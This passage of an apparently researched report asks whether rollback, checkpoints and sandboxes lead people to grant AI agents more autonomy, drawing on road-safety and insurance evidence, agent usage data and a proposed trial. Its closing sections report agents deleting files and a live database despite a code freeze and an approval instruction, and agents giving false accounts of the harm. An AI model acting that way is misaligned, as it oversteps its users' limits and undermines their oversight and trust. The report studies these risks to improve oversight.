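Researchers disagree more about how seat belt laws affect people outside the car. Harvey and Durbin studied Britain's 1983 belt law and estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They cautioned that something other than the law might explain the rise. Evans and Graham, using data from all 50 American states, estimated that belt laws reduced deaths in cars by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, the laws were associated with increases of 8.7% in pedestrian deaths and 14.3% in cyclist deaths.

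These percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose 1,000 people in cars, 200 pedestrians and 25 cyclists die each year in one place. If Evans and Graham's figures all applied there, 80 fewer people in cars would die, and about 21 more pedestrians and cyclists would. The extra deaths would offset 26% of the lives saved in cars. The law would still save about 59 lives overall, but only people in cars would benefit, while pedestrians and cyclists would bear the extra risk.

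The best-known part of Peltzman's argument, that harm shifts from drivers to pedestrians, remains unproven for seat belts. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that belt laws clearly reduced deaths and found no evidence that wearing belts had a significant effect on driving. Houston and Richardson (2007), using American data from 1985 to 2002, found that pedestrian death rates were lower where more people wore belts.

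### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. One German analyst estimated that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%. A study in Munich is one of the strongest in the field because researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes.

Drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and the total did not change. They took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and drove faster. They also had more accidents on slippery roads, perhaps because they expected too much of the brakes. But the added crashes seem to have been less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. Science Serving Society therefore counts the result as a partial offset, although the offset is complete by number of crashes alone.

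Taxi drivers in Oslo whose cars had anti-lock brakes stayed an average of 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, which is about 50 feet closer at 60 miles per hour. The same study found less compensation for airbags, as Elvik's rule predicts.

Studies of crash records are harder to interpret, because crash rates can change even when people drive the same way. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet American roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, most likely because they stopped faster than the car behind could. A safety device can therefore shift harm to other people even if the driver it protects is as careful as before.

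In Australia, Delaney and Newstead (2004) found that cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles but about 36% more crashes in which the car left the road. According to Vrolix, the overall risk did not change. A 2004 report from the Royal Automobile Club of Victoria gives similar figures of 18% fewer multi-vehicle collisions and 35% more run-off-road crashes.

Two other results make it risky to generalise even about anti-lock brakes. A 1995 American analysis found more rollovers and more collisions with fixed objects among cars with these brakes, but when one of its researchers repeated the work in 2000 with more cars, only the rise in rollovers remained statistically significant. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2010 that motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash. Riders who choose such brakes may already be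 more careful, so the brakes may not account for the whole difference.

### Acceleration, street lights and crossings

The clearest measurement of an offset comes from an experiment on private roads. A driver sat in a stationary car and decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters could restrict the car's acceleration, and let the driver practise with each setting first. Full acceleration let drivers clear the road sooner, which would have given them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety if they had waited for the same gaps. Instead, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the added safety (0.37 / 0.50).

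This seems a large offset, but the drivers knew exactly what the extra power could do and only had to choose a gap, while drivers on a real road have other reasons for deciding when to go. The experiment shows that people can adjust quite precisely to protection they understand, so it is useful for thinking about a developer who has used checkpoints for months.

Street lighting led to less risk compensation. Researchers in Norway recorded the speeds of more than 270,000 vehicles on a road before and after it got lights, and compared them with speeds in daylight and on an unlit stretch of the same road. Drivers went faster under the lights and reported being less alert. But a review of other lighting projects found that deaths in darkness fell by 64% on average, so the faster driving probably cancels only a small part of the benefit.

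At one railway crossing, though, drivers may have offset the whole safety benefit of a clearer view. Ward and Wilde observed the crossing before and after workers cleared the view of the track. Drivers approached faster afterward, and the researchers could find no net gain in safety. Drivers at another crossing, where nothing had changed, drove as before. Wilde's theory predicts this result, but the evidence comes from a single crossing and from estimated safety margins, since collisions there are too rare to count.

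The effect of painting a pedestrian crossing can depend on the road. A study of 2,000 sites in 30 American cities compared marked crossings with similar unmarked ones. On two-lane roads, markings made no significant difference to how often drivers hit pedestrians. On busy roads with several lanes, drivers hit pedestrians more often at the marked crossings. Many of these crashes happened when one car stopped and a second, in the next lane, did not. A pedestrian who sees the first car stop may assume the next lane is safe too and no longer check it.

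### Racing drivers

Economists often cite NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, as a case of strong risk compensation. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) looked for compensation in NASCAR, where safety equipment changes on known dates and every crash is public. Pope and Tollison, quoted by Econlib, later studied a mandatory head and neck restraint for drivers. The restraint almost eliminated serious injuries, but accidents per race increased.

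If the restraint caused the extra accidents, drivers took more risks and were still much safer. The restraint doesn't protect the car, so damage to cars presumably rose. Because accidents increased while injuries fell, judging the restraint by either one alone would be misleading.

Racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to respond to safety equipment by taking more risk. They know what equipment they have, they are skilled enough to use a small margin of extra safety, and they can win by taking a corner faster. Someone driving a family car with the same restraint would gain much less from going faster.

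### Helmets and HIV prevention

In one experiment, adults who normally wore a bicycle helmet rode more slowly without one, while those who normally didn't wear one rode at the same speed either way. This suggests that giving people protection may affect their behavior less than taking it away once they are used to it. Henderson's decision to slow down when his daughter unbuckled her seat belt is limited as evidence in the same way, because it only shows what he did with less protection than usual. Similarly, a developer might become much more cautious if her checkpoints stopped working, even if she hadn't become much less cautious when she first got them.

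Other people can also respond to someone's helmet. Walker measured the gap that 2,500 vehicles in England left when passing a cyclist. It averaged 1.2 to 1.3 metres, and was 8.5 centimetres smaller when the cyclist wore a helmet. Another researcher reanalysed the data and argued that the difference didn't matter for safety because drivers still left more than a metre, but Walker disagreed. For agents, the equivalent would be an administrator who gives an employee wider database access because the employee works in a sandbox, even though she is as careful as before.

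Studies of skiers have also had mixed results. Some found that people with helmets ski faster, and others found no link between helmets and risky behaviour. Most of them compare people who chose to wear a helmet with people who didn't, and fast skiers may simply be more likely to buy one.

Medical prevention offers a closer test, because a treatment often protects against one disease and not against others that people catch in the same way. Male circumcision lowers a man's chance of getting HIV. Across 15 studies of men who have sex with men, researchers found that circumcised men were no more likely than others to skip condoms or have several partners. A 2007 article in the *Lancet*, however, argued that condoms themselves seem to encourage risky sex.

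The evidence is also less reassuring for pre-exposure prophylaxis, in which people take drugs in advance to prevent HIV. The drugs work, but some studies have found that people who take them use condoms less. The drugs don't prevent other sexually transmitted infections, so those can become more common even as HIV becomes rarer. The developer runs a similar risk if checkpoints lead her to drop all her approvals, including those for emails and payments, which checkpoints can't undo.

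Circumcision and the drugs may affect risk-taking differently because a man who takes a pill every day is regularly reminded that he is protected, while someone circumcised years ago has no such reminder. The man taking the pill may also have started it so that he could worry less. This explanation fits Hedlund's conditions, but the studies don't test it.

### When insurance pays

Insurance is a more direct test of moral hazard, because it changes who pays for an accident without making the accident less harmful. From 1970, most American states made drivers buy insurance. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by 2%. An earlier Canadian study also found more accidents after Quebec changed its insurance system, but couldn't separate the effect of compulsory cover from that of the other changes.

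Some states adopted no-fault insurance laws, which limited drivers' liability for injuries they caused. Landes compared states with and without these laws and estimated that moderate limits led to 2% to 5% more fatal accidents, and strict limits to as many as 10% to 15% more. Two later studies found no such rise. Cummins and colleagues then accounted for the possibility that a state's accident record had affected whether it adopted the laws, and again found increases, of roughly 7% to 14% depending on the method.

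Risky people may buy more cover, which is a difficulty in all insurance research. Israel dealt with this by following more than 30,000 customers of one Illinois insurer for ten years. He found that people made slightly fewer claims when a claim would cost them more in future premiums. Because the comparison allowed for lasting differences between customers, it is better evidence of moral hazard than a simple comparison of insured and uninsured drivers.

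These results give some support to Bhatia and Neuman's worry about developers who don't pay for their agents' mistakes. They also suggest the response could be smaller when people still have something to lose. An insured driver still doesn't want to be in a crash, but a software company may never hear about a customer whose data leaked.

### Do offsets usually stay below half?

Vrolix writes in her review of road safety that people's responses tend to reduce the gains from safety programmes but generally do not eliminate them. Writers sometimes credit her with showing that risk compensation usually cancels less than half of a safety measure's benefit, but her review gives no such figure. Because it covers road safety, it can't support a general rule about helmets, medicine or software.

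The review would also be a poor basis for an average, because it was written to present evidence that supports risk compensation. Its section on seat belts cites Cohen and Einav for someone else's result from New Jersey but omits their own, which goes against the theory. Its conclusion is inconsistent about the size of the effect. It states that risk compensation generally doesn't cancel out safety gains, but then endorses Wilde's much stronger view that only measures that change people's desired level of risk will work.

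A typical offset would be hard to calculate even from a complete set of studies. The offset for the same device can differ depending on whether it is measured by deaths, crashes or following distances, as the Munich taxis show. Many studies also provide no way to tell how much the device would have helped if nobody had changed their behaviour, so the offset can't be calculated as a share of that benefit. Science Serving Society considered the uncertainty generally too high to estimate exact values and only sorted measures into broad groups.

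The road evidence suggests that risk compensation usually offsets only part of a safety measure's benefit, but it is not precise enough to show that the offset is usually below half. In the model of checkpoints, an offset of 39% came with a 58% rise in losses outside the protected scope. Even a reliable average below half would therefore be little help in estimating those losses, which are the harm that matters most here.

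### Levees

A levee is a bank along a river that keeps floods off the land behind it. When the land seems safe, people build on it. If a flood later comes over or breaks through the levee, it can do more damage than it would have without the levee, because there is more to destroy. Researchers call this the levee effect.

Imagine a town with 1,000 houses on a flood plain. In any year, there is a 10% chance of an ordinary flood that does $20,000 of damage to each house, and a 1% chance of an extreme one that does $100,000. The expected annual damage is $3,000 per house, or $3 million for the town. A levee that stops every ordinary flood but no extreme ones reduces this to $1 million.

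Now suppose that the town grows to 2,500 houses because the land is dry most of the time.

| | Houses | Expected damage per year | Damage in an extreme flood |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| No levee | 1,000 | $3 million | $100 million |
| Levee, no new building | 1,000 | $1 million | $100 million |
| Levee, town grows | 2,500 | $2.5 million | $250 million |

The new houses cancel 75% of the levee's expected benefit. The town is still better off on average, and would be until it reached 3,000 houses. The levee did not make an extreme flood more likely or deeper, but such a flood now costs two and a half times as much because people built more houses in its path.

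This can happen without any householder becoming careless. The people who already lived there may behave as before, while newcomers move in who would never have bought a house on wet land. A survey of existing residents would then find no risk compensation. Similarly, a company could survey its experienced users of agents, find them as careful as ever, and miss the departments that started using agents only because someone told them that everything could be undone.

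It is difficult to measure how much of the new construction a levee causes, because officials are likely to build levees where a town is already growing. Comparing the town with empty land elsewhere would exaggerate the effect. If 1,000 of the 1,500 new houses would have been built anyway, the town without a levee would have 2,000 houses and an expected loss of $6 million a year. The levee would then save $3.5 million a year and add $50 million, not $150 million, to the cost of an extreme flood.

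Even 30 years of records can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the levee look safer than it is. If an extreme flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 74% chance that none will happen in 30 years. A researcher with records from those years would see that ordinary floods had stopped and nothing else had gone wrong. The town's planners would see the same, and might allow more building because of the levee's good record.

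Checkpoints closely resemble levees, but there are differences. A levee fails when a flood is too big for it, while a file checkpoint usually gives no protection against some kinds of harm, such as those from emails and payments, however small. The developer can also reduce her agent's autonomy in seconds, whereas a town can't easily move 1,500 houses. Reducing autonomy becomes harder once a firm has dismissed the people who used to do the work or built its daily routine around unattended agents.

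A town that wants a levee can limit the extra houses by restricting construction on the lowest land, much as the developer can keep the payment key to herself.

### Which cases most resemble an agent user

Hedlund's conditions explain some but not all of the differences between these results. The table's judgements about each condition are rough.

| Protection | Do people notice it? | Reward for taking more risk | Freedom to take it | Response |
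| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Seat belts | Yes, but not in the handling of the car | Small | Fairly large | Little or none in the best test of ordinary driving |
| Anti-lock brakes | Yes, when braking hard | Some time saved | Fairly large | Faster driving; no net change in crashes in Munich |
| Street lighting | Yes | Some time saved | Fairly large | Faster, less alert driving; large benefit remains |
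| Head-and-neck restraint in racing | Yes | A better chance of winning | Large, within the rules | More accidents, far fewer serious injuries |
| Drugs that prevent HIV | Yes, with every dose | Sex without condoms | Large | Less condom use in some studies |
| Levees | Often only as dry land | Cheap, convenient land | Depends on planning rules | More building, by an uncertain amount |

A self-employed developer with checkpoints meets all of Hedlund's conditions, so she is more like the racing driver than the commuter in a seat belt. The drugs are the closest match for protection that covers one harm but not another, and the levee is the closest match for protection that attracts new people and property. An employee whose settings are locked has less freedom than anyone in the table, so these cases probably overstate how much she would change her behavior.

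The figures from these studies shouldn't be applied to developers using AI agents. The 74% offset at the crossroads comes from drivers who had practised with two known levels of acceleration and had one decision to make. A developer chooses among many tasks and often can't tell how much safer a sandbox has made any of them. Most of the road studies also measure how people perform a task themselves, whereas a developer using an agent decides how much of the task to hand over and how closely to check the result.

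The response may also change with time. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, motor insurance claims fell by 40%, apparently because drivers took more care on unfamiliar roads. Claims returned to normal within about six weeks, and deaths did so in about two years. A study of only the first month would have made the improvement look permanent. Agent users may be cautious with a new rewind menu at first and relax only after using it to recover from a few mistakes, so a study of their first weeks could miss most of the effect.

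## Whether people give AI agents more autonomy when errors can be undone

No published experiment seems to have randomly given undo to half of an agent's users and compared how much work each half delegated. Bhatia and Neuman describe the link between rollbacks and authorisation as "largely unexamined". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) predicts that rollbacks could weaken users' incentives to monitor their agents, but offers no data. The available evidence comes from a small study of students, two surveys of software developers and Anthropic's records of how people use Claude Code. Developers say they give agents more autonomy in a safe environment, and more experienced Claude Code users do give it more autonomy, but nobody has shown that protection is the reason.

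### What students and developers report

The study closest to a direct test is *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, for five tasks such as finding a payment deadline and planning two days' work. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. When the agent had to email a professor, their trust dropped most sharply, to 3.10, and their wish to be asked first was strongest, at 4.65.

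This fits the idea that people hold back when they can't undo a mistake, but the email was also the only action that an outsider would see. The researchers classed a second task as irreversible, checking that an assignment was ready to submit, but students did not respond to it in the same way. The agent only checked files in that task and submitted nothing, so only one of the five tasks included an irreversible act. No student did the same task with and without undo. The students also had to use the agent every time, so their ratings show what they wanted, which may differ from what they would have chosen to delegate.

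Students in the study were also unhappy when the agent acted without a preview, even when they rated the result as successful. This suggests that undo might increase autonomy less than its designers hope. If people object mainly to actions they did not authorise, being able to reverse those actions may not satisfy them.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts in such an environment. This is risk compensation as this report defines it, but it may do little harm, because these interviewees relied on the sandbox for work inside it and wanted further approval for anything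 outside it.

Another interviewee used backups and Git so that mistakes could be undone, but still read each permission prompt and approved it by hand, which they called exhausting. When an agent in a confined environment asked to delete the C drive, this person wanted to know why.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents an open question about what would lead them to grant more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability and only 19% mentioned ways to limit or undo damage, such as rollbacks, checkpoints and sandboxes. This is far below the 82% in the other survey, but respondents there could easily tick "isolated environment" on a list. People answering an open question may leave out a feature that would sway them.

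Wu and colleagues also tested whether the autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities was linked to the safeguards they used. If safeguards led to more autonomy, developers who used them would tend to grant more of it, but none of the 110 pairs of an activity and a safeguard had a statistically significant link. This is only weak evidence against risk compensation, because some of the safeguards, such as approval requirements and access limits, directly reduce autonomy. Cautious developers may also use more safeguards and grant less autonomy, which could hide any increase that safeguards cause among other developers.

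The same survey found that developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review. This held for 48 of 77 combinations of an activity and a type of action. So developers who delegate a lot don't seem to make up for it with closer review or more safeguards. Many may be more comfortable with risk.

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their autonomy ratings, while average differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. This matters for the earlier model, in which losses outside the protected scope grow because one setting covers everything. However, the remaining 70.3% of the variation is unexplained, and some of it may come from developers who vary autonomy by activity but in different ways from one another.

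### Usage data from Claude Code

Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which has better data on behaviour than any survey can provide. A turn is the work the agent does until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Result | Whose use |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Permission prompts | 84% fewer with the sandbox | Anthropic's own staff |
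| Prompts that users approve | About 93% | Claude Code users |
| Sessions with full auto-approve | Roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions | Users who signed up after 19 September 2025 |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% at around 10 sessions; around 9% among more experienced users | The same group |
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025; over 45 minutes in early January 2026 | All interactive use |
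| Human interventions per session | 5.4 in August 2025; 3.3 in December | Anthropic's own staff |

None of these figures compares users who had a protective feature with similar users who did not.

The 84% drop in prompts isn't by itself evidence of risk compensation. Anthropic designed the sandbox to remove prompts, so their number would have fallen even if no user had felt any safer. Evidence of risk compensation would have to come from changes that the sandbox doesn't make automatically, such as users giving the agent larger tasks or more passwords.

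A careful user would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% of the actions were fine, so the 93% figure doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Suppose a user sees 100 prompts and refuses seven. If a sandbox removes 84 typical prompts, it also removes about six of the refusals, and it then has to prevent whatever harm those refusals would have prevented. The removed prompts may well be safer than average, though, because the user still gets a prompt when an action tries to reach outside the sandbox.

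The longest turns, where the growth occurred, make up only one turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests they may have shortened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. The sandbox came out on 20 October 2025, while the longest turns were growing, but Anthropic did not report whether these turns grew more among people who used it.

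Anthropic also had Claude rate nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers run through its API. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi put more than half of the tools that do more than read in their most severe class. The definitions differ, but agents probably have tools for irreversible actions much more often than they use them. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 500 actions overnight would take about four irreversible ones.

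### Other reasons for autonomy to rise

Users were already paying less attention to permission prompts before they had a sandbox. Anthropic found that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and it built the sandbox partly in response. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Someone who turns on auto-approve after a thousand prompts may just be tired of clicking, and might do so even without checkpoints.

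Wanting to give an agent more autonomy can also lead people to add protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes setting up a sandbox and turning off permission prompts as two ways to escape approval fatigue. Developers who have already decided to let an agent run overnight may choose the sandbox because it is safer. A survey would then show that people with sandboxes grant more autonomy, even though the sandbox did not make these developers bolder and may have kept them from turning off the prompts instead.

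Better models are another likely cause. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the staff intervened less often. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to hand it a decision.

Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole explanation, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new release. But users may take a while to notice that a model has improved. Participants in the belief study changed their minds only about half as much as the evidence warranted under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. If Claude Code's users are similar, a sudden improvement could still raise autonomy gradually. A protective feature that people adopted gradually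 would produce the same smooth curve, so it's impossible to tell from the curve's shape whether better models or such a feature caused the rise.

The users who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. Anyone who signed up after 19 September 2025 and got that far before Anthropic published its figures on 18 February 2026 must have averaged about five sessions a day. Suppose 20 of 100 new users auto-approve in 60% of their sessions and the other 80 do so in 10%, for an average of 20%. If all of the first 20 keep using the agent but only 10 of the other 80 do, the average rises to 43% without anyone changing their habits. Some of the increase in Anthropic's figures probably does come from experience, but the published averages don't show how much.

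Claude Code required manual approval by default when Anthropic collected these data, so some of the increase may come from people finding an option they had always wanted. Recent versions start in auto mode, which will make later figures hard to compare with these.

### What the rise in interruptions means

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. They would probably interrupt less often if protection had simply made them careless. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have changed how they supervise. New users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

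Permission prompts are only one kind of oversight, so counting auto-approvals alone would exaggerate how much oversight has fallen. Based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) describes at least four kinds: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

But users may interrupt a larger share of turns without watching more closely, because longer turns give them more time to interrupt. A user who interrupts 5% of turns will interrupt about 9% if her turns become 1.8 times as long and her chance of interrupting in any given minute stays the same. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction.

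Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

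The averages also don't show whether the users who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Some users could be watching closely while others leave the agent unattended all night. Readers could tell only if Anthropic published a separate interruption rate for auto-approved sessions.

Even if the same users do both, moving from approval to interruption changes which mistakes they can stop. The developer with the mail-order site can interrupt an agent that is partway through renaming 400 files and rewind whatever her checkpoints cover. She is unlikely to stop an email before it goes out. Supervising by interruption works best when early mistakes are easy to reverse, so a rise in interruptions is compatible with risk compensation. It suggests that users are still supervising, but in a way that gives little protection against a single irreversible step.

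### Evidence from other kinds of automation

Experiments on automation in general suggest that protection could make people take either more or less risk. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports three experiments in which automation made people take fewer risks. People felt less in control and took less risk as the level of automation rose, but they felt more in control and took more risk when the automation was more reliable.

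Undo might affect users the way reliability does, since a user who can reverse the agent's mistakes may feel more in control. If so, a checkpoint would encourage her to take more risk. But if she then raises the agent's autonomy, she may feel less in control and become more cautious. This is a guess based on experiments that did not involve undo, so it doesn't establish which effect would be larger.

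People can also stop watching closely without deciding to take more risk. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely while busy with other tasks. In their own survey, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. If checkpoints make it seem safe to run three agents at once, the user may watch each one less closely despite meaning to be as careful as before.

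Another study they cite found that programmers who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. This isn't risk compensation, because the assistant was not a protective feature, but it shows that people can misjudge how safe their software is while doing the work themselves. The earlier model suggests that this kind of mistake matters a lot when a user thinks a rewind covers more than it does.

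Shneiderman's rule that undo encourages exploration rests on experience of interface design, so it would need separate testing with agents.

### A trial that could separate the explanations

A company with many users could test for risk compensation when it releases a protective feature, such as rollback for shell commands. It could give the feature to a random half of its users first and to the rest six months later. Random assignment should make the two halves similar in experience, patience and willingness to take risks.

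The company should also vary how clearly it explains the limits of protection. Half of the users in each group would see a plain list of what no rollback in the product can undo, including emails, payments and leaked data. The other half would see an ordinary short description of the product's features. Users without the new feature can get the list too, because they can't undo those actions either. Including them would show whether the list makes everyone more cautious or only corrects mistaken beliefs about the rollback.

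*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a similar design with only 80 volunteers, who each approve or deny 12 actions by an agent. Two of its four interfaces show the same facts, organised differently, so the experiment can separate the effect of clearer presentation from that of extra information.

Users with and without rollback need the same model, default settings and permission prompts. If rollback removed any prompts, the trial would repeat the problem with the 84% figure. The company should also avoid telling the agent which users have rollback, because that information might make the agent itself act more boldly, and the trial would then measure the agent's response together with the user's.

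| Outcome | What to record |
| :-- | :-- |
| Auto-approve | Whether each user turns it on, and in what share of sessions |
| Task size | Files and actions per task; length of unattended runs |
| Credentials | Which passwords and services the agent can use, especially live databases and payments |
| Attention | Time spent on changes and prompts; interruptions in auto-approved sessions |
| Exposure outside the protected scope | Emails, payments and other irreversible actions that nobody reviewed first |
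| Losses outside the protected scope | Confirmed cost of each incident, including costs to customers |

The company should record what users do, because people can miss their own lapses, as some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did. Reported trust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants checked or rejected the AI's help in 79% of the trials in which they reported high trust. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes a more direct measure, in which researchers record whether users carry out an operation themselves or hand it to an agent.

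### How many users the trial would need

Suppose that 20% of users turn on auto-approve without the new feature, and the company wants to detect a rise to 25%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. These choices give the standard values 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

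= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090 users per group.

The number of users a trial needs depends on how many already auto-approve. If half do, detecting a rise to 55% takes about 1,560 users per group. Claude Code now starts in auto mode, so a trial there could start everyone in Manual mode or focus on credentials and task size.

Testing whether the plain list changes the effect of rollback takes more people. If the share is 25% among users who have rollback and the short description, and 20% in the other three groups, the company needs about 2,100 users in each group. It may also need to assign whole firms to a group, since colleagues share settings and advice. With ten users per firm and a modest correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the original 1,090 becomes about 1,580.

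A large company could manage this easily. Anthropic, for example, later published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Changes in the rate of rare losses would be harder to detect. If one user in 1,000 suffers a serious loss outside the protected scope during the trial, detecting a 25% increase would take about 282,000 users per group, and detecting a doubling would take about 23,500 per group.

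The company should therefore also count unreviewed irreversible actions, which are much more common than serious losses. If users with rollback let their agents send twice as many unreviewed emails, the expected harm from emails will probably rise, even if nothing goes badly wrong during the trial. It might not rise if the added emails are safer than the old ones, so reviewers who don't know which group a user belongs to should grade a sample of the emails by how much harm each could do.

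### How to read the results

If people with rollback let agents edit more files unattended but still approve as many emails and payments themselves, supporters of undo will have good evidence that extra autonomy can stay within what undo covers. If unreviewed emails and payments rise only among users who saw the short description, those users probably misunderstood what is covered, and a clearer list should fix the problem. A rise among users who saw the full list would suggest another cause, such as a single setting for every action or losses that fall on customers. Comparing products with and without separate settings could help distinguish these causes. If a trial large enough to detect a change finds none in any outcome, that would support the critics who think fear of risk compensation is a poor reason to delay protection.

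A laboratory experiment could test the more specific claim that people become careless about irreversible steps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Salerno and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, report that people explicitly approved most of those seven. Researchers could run a similar simulation in which a random half of participants can rewind file changes, then compare how often each half approves a harmful email, which can't be undone. Nobody would suffer a real loss, so harmful actions could be common enough to study with a few hundred people. But participants would know that nothing is at stake, which might make them less careful than at work.

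Neither study would cover everyone protection affects. A trial among existing users would miss companies that start using agents only because of rollback, like people who move to a floodplain because a levee protects it. To include them, a vendor could offer rollback to a random half of the companies that have declined to use agents, then compare how many in each half sign up and what access they grant.

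A trial of users also can't test Bhatia and Neuman's main claim, that developers will require less confidence before an agent acts. The developer chooses that cutoff for everyone, so there may be only one decision per product to observe. Independent researchers could give the same ambiguous requests to many agents before and after their developers add rollback, and record how often each agent asks the user before acting. They would need similar products without rollback for comparison, because agents might also ask less often as their models improve.

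## Damage that checkpoints and sandboxes do not cover

Nobody seems to have run these trials, but users have publicly described hundreds of cases where an agent did damage. Their accounts are good evidence of how agents do damage despite protective features, but much weaker evidence that the features led anyone to take more risks, because someone who has just lost a database will usually write about what the agent did rather than why it had the password.

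### A survey of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues, who also built YoloFS, gathered the broadest collection, with 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Users filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

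Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it had hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. The table covers the 207 reports of harm or attacks. Each row leaves out reports where the answer was unknown.

| Question | Findings |
| :-- | :-- |
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or changed files, 44%; deleted them, 39%; leaked secrets, 17% |
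| Did the harm reach beyond the project? | Yes, 42% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing were wrong, 68%; apologised, 21%; gave a false account, 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once, 83%; later, 10%; never, 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily, 31%; with a lot of effort, 29%; only partly, 17%; not at all, 23% |

Harm outside the project is a problem for anyone relying on Git or on a checkpoint like Kiro's, which covers only the working folder. In 77 of the 290 reports, the product restricted the agent's file tools but not shell commands that could do the same things.

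Some users turned off protection because it was too strict. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Sandboxes blocked tests and builds, and some users turned them off because of repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox. These users took on more risk because protection got in their way, not because it made them feel safe.

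None of this shows how often agents do damage. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot in 28, but these counts don't show which is safer, because the survey doesn't measure how many people used each product or how readily they complain in public. Users are also more likely to post about serious losses. Suppose agents make 1,000 mistakes and users can easily reverse 900 of them. If users report 1% of the reversible mistakes and 10% of the others, ten of the 19 reports will describe lasting damage, although only a tenth of the mistakes caused any. Leaked secrets are probably underreported, since the victim may never find out.

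In 80 reports (28%), the user had let the agent act without permission prompts. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users had full auto-approve on in roughly 20% to 40% of sessions, depending on their experience. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but auto-approve doesn't appear to be unusually common among the reports. Zhong and colleagues blame approval fatigue, which can set in even if users don't trust a rollback to work.

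The survey covers only files, and its labels can't show what people thought was protecting them. Four widely reported cases give more detail.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent when the agent deleted his database. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The freeze did not technically block the agent from running the commands that deleted the database.

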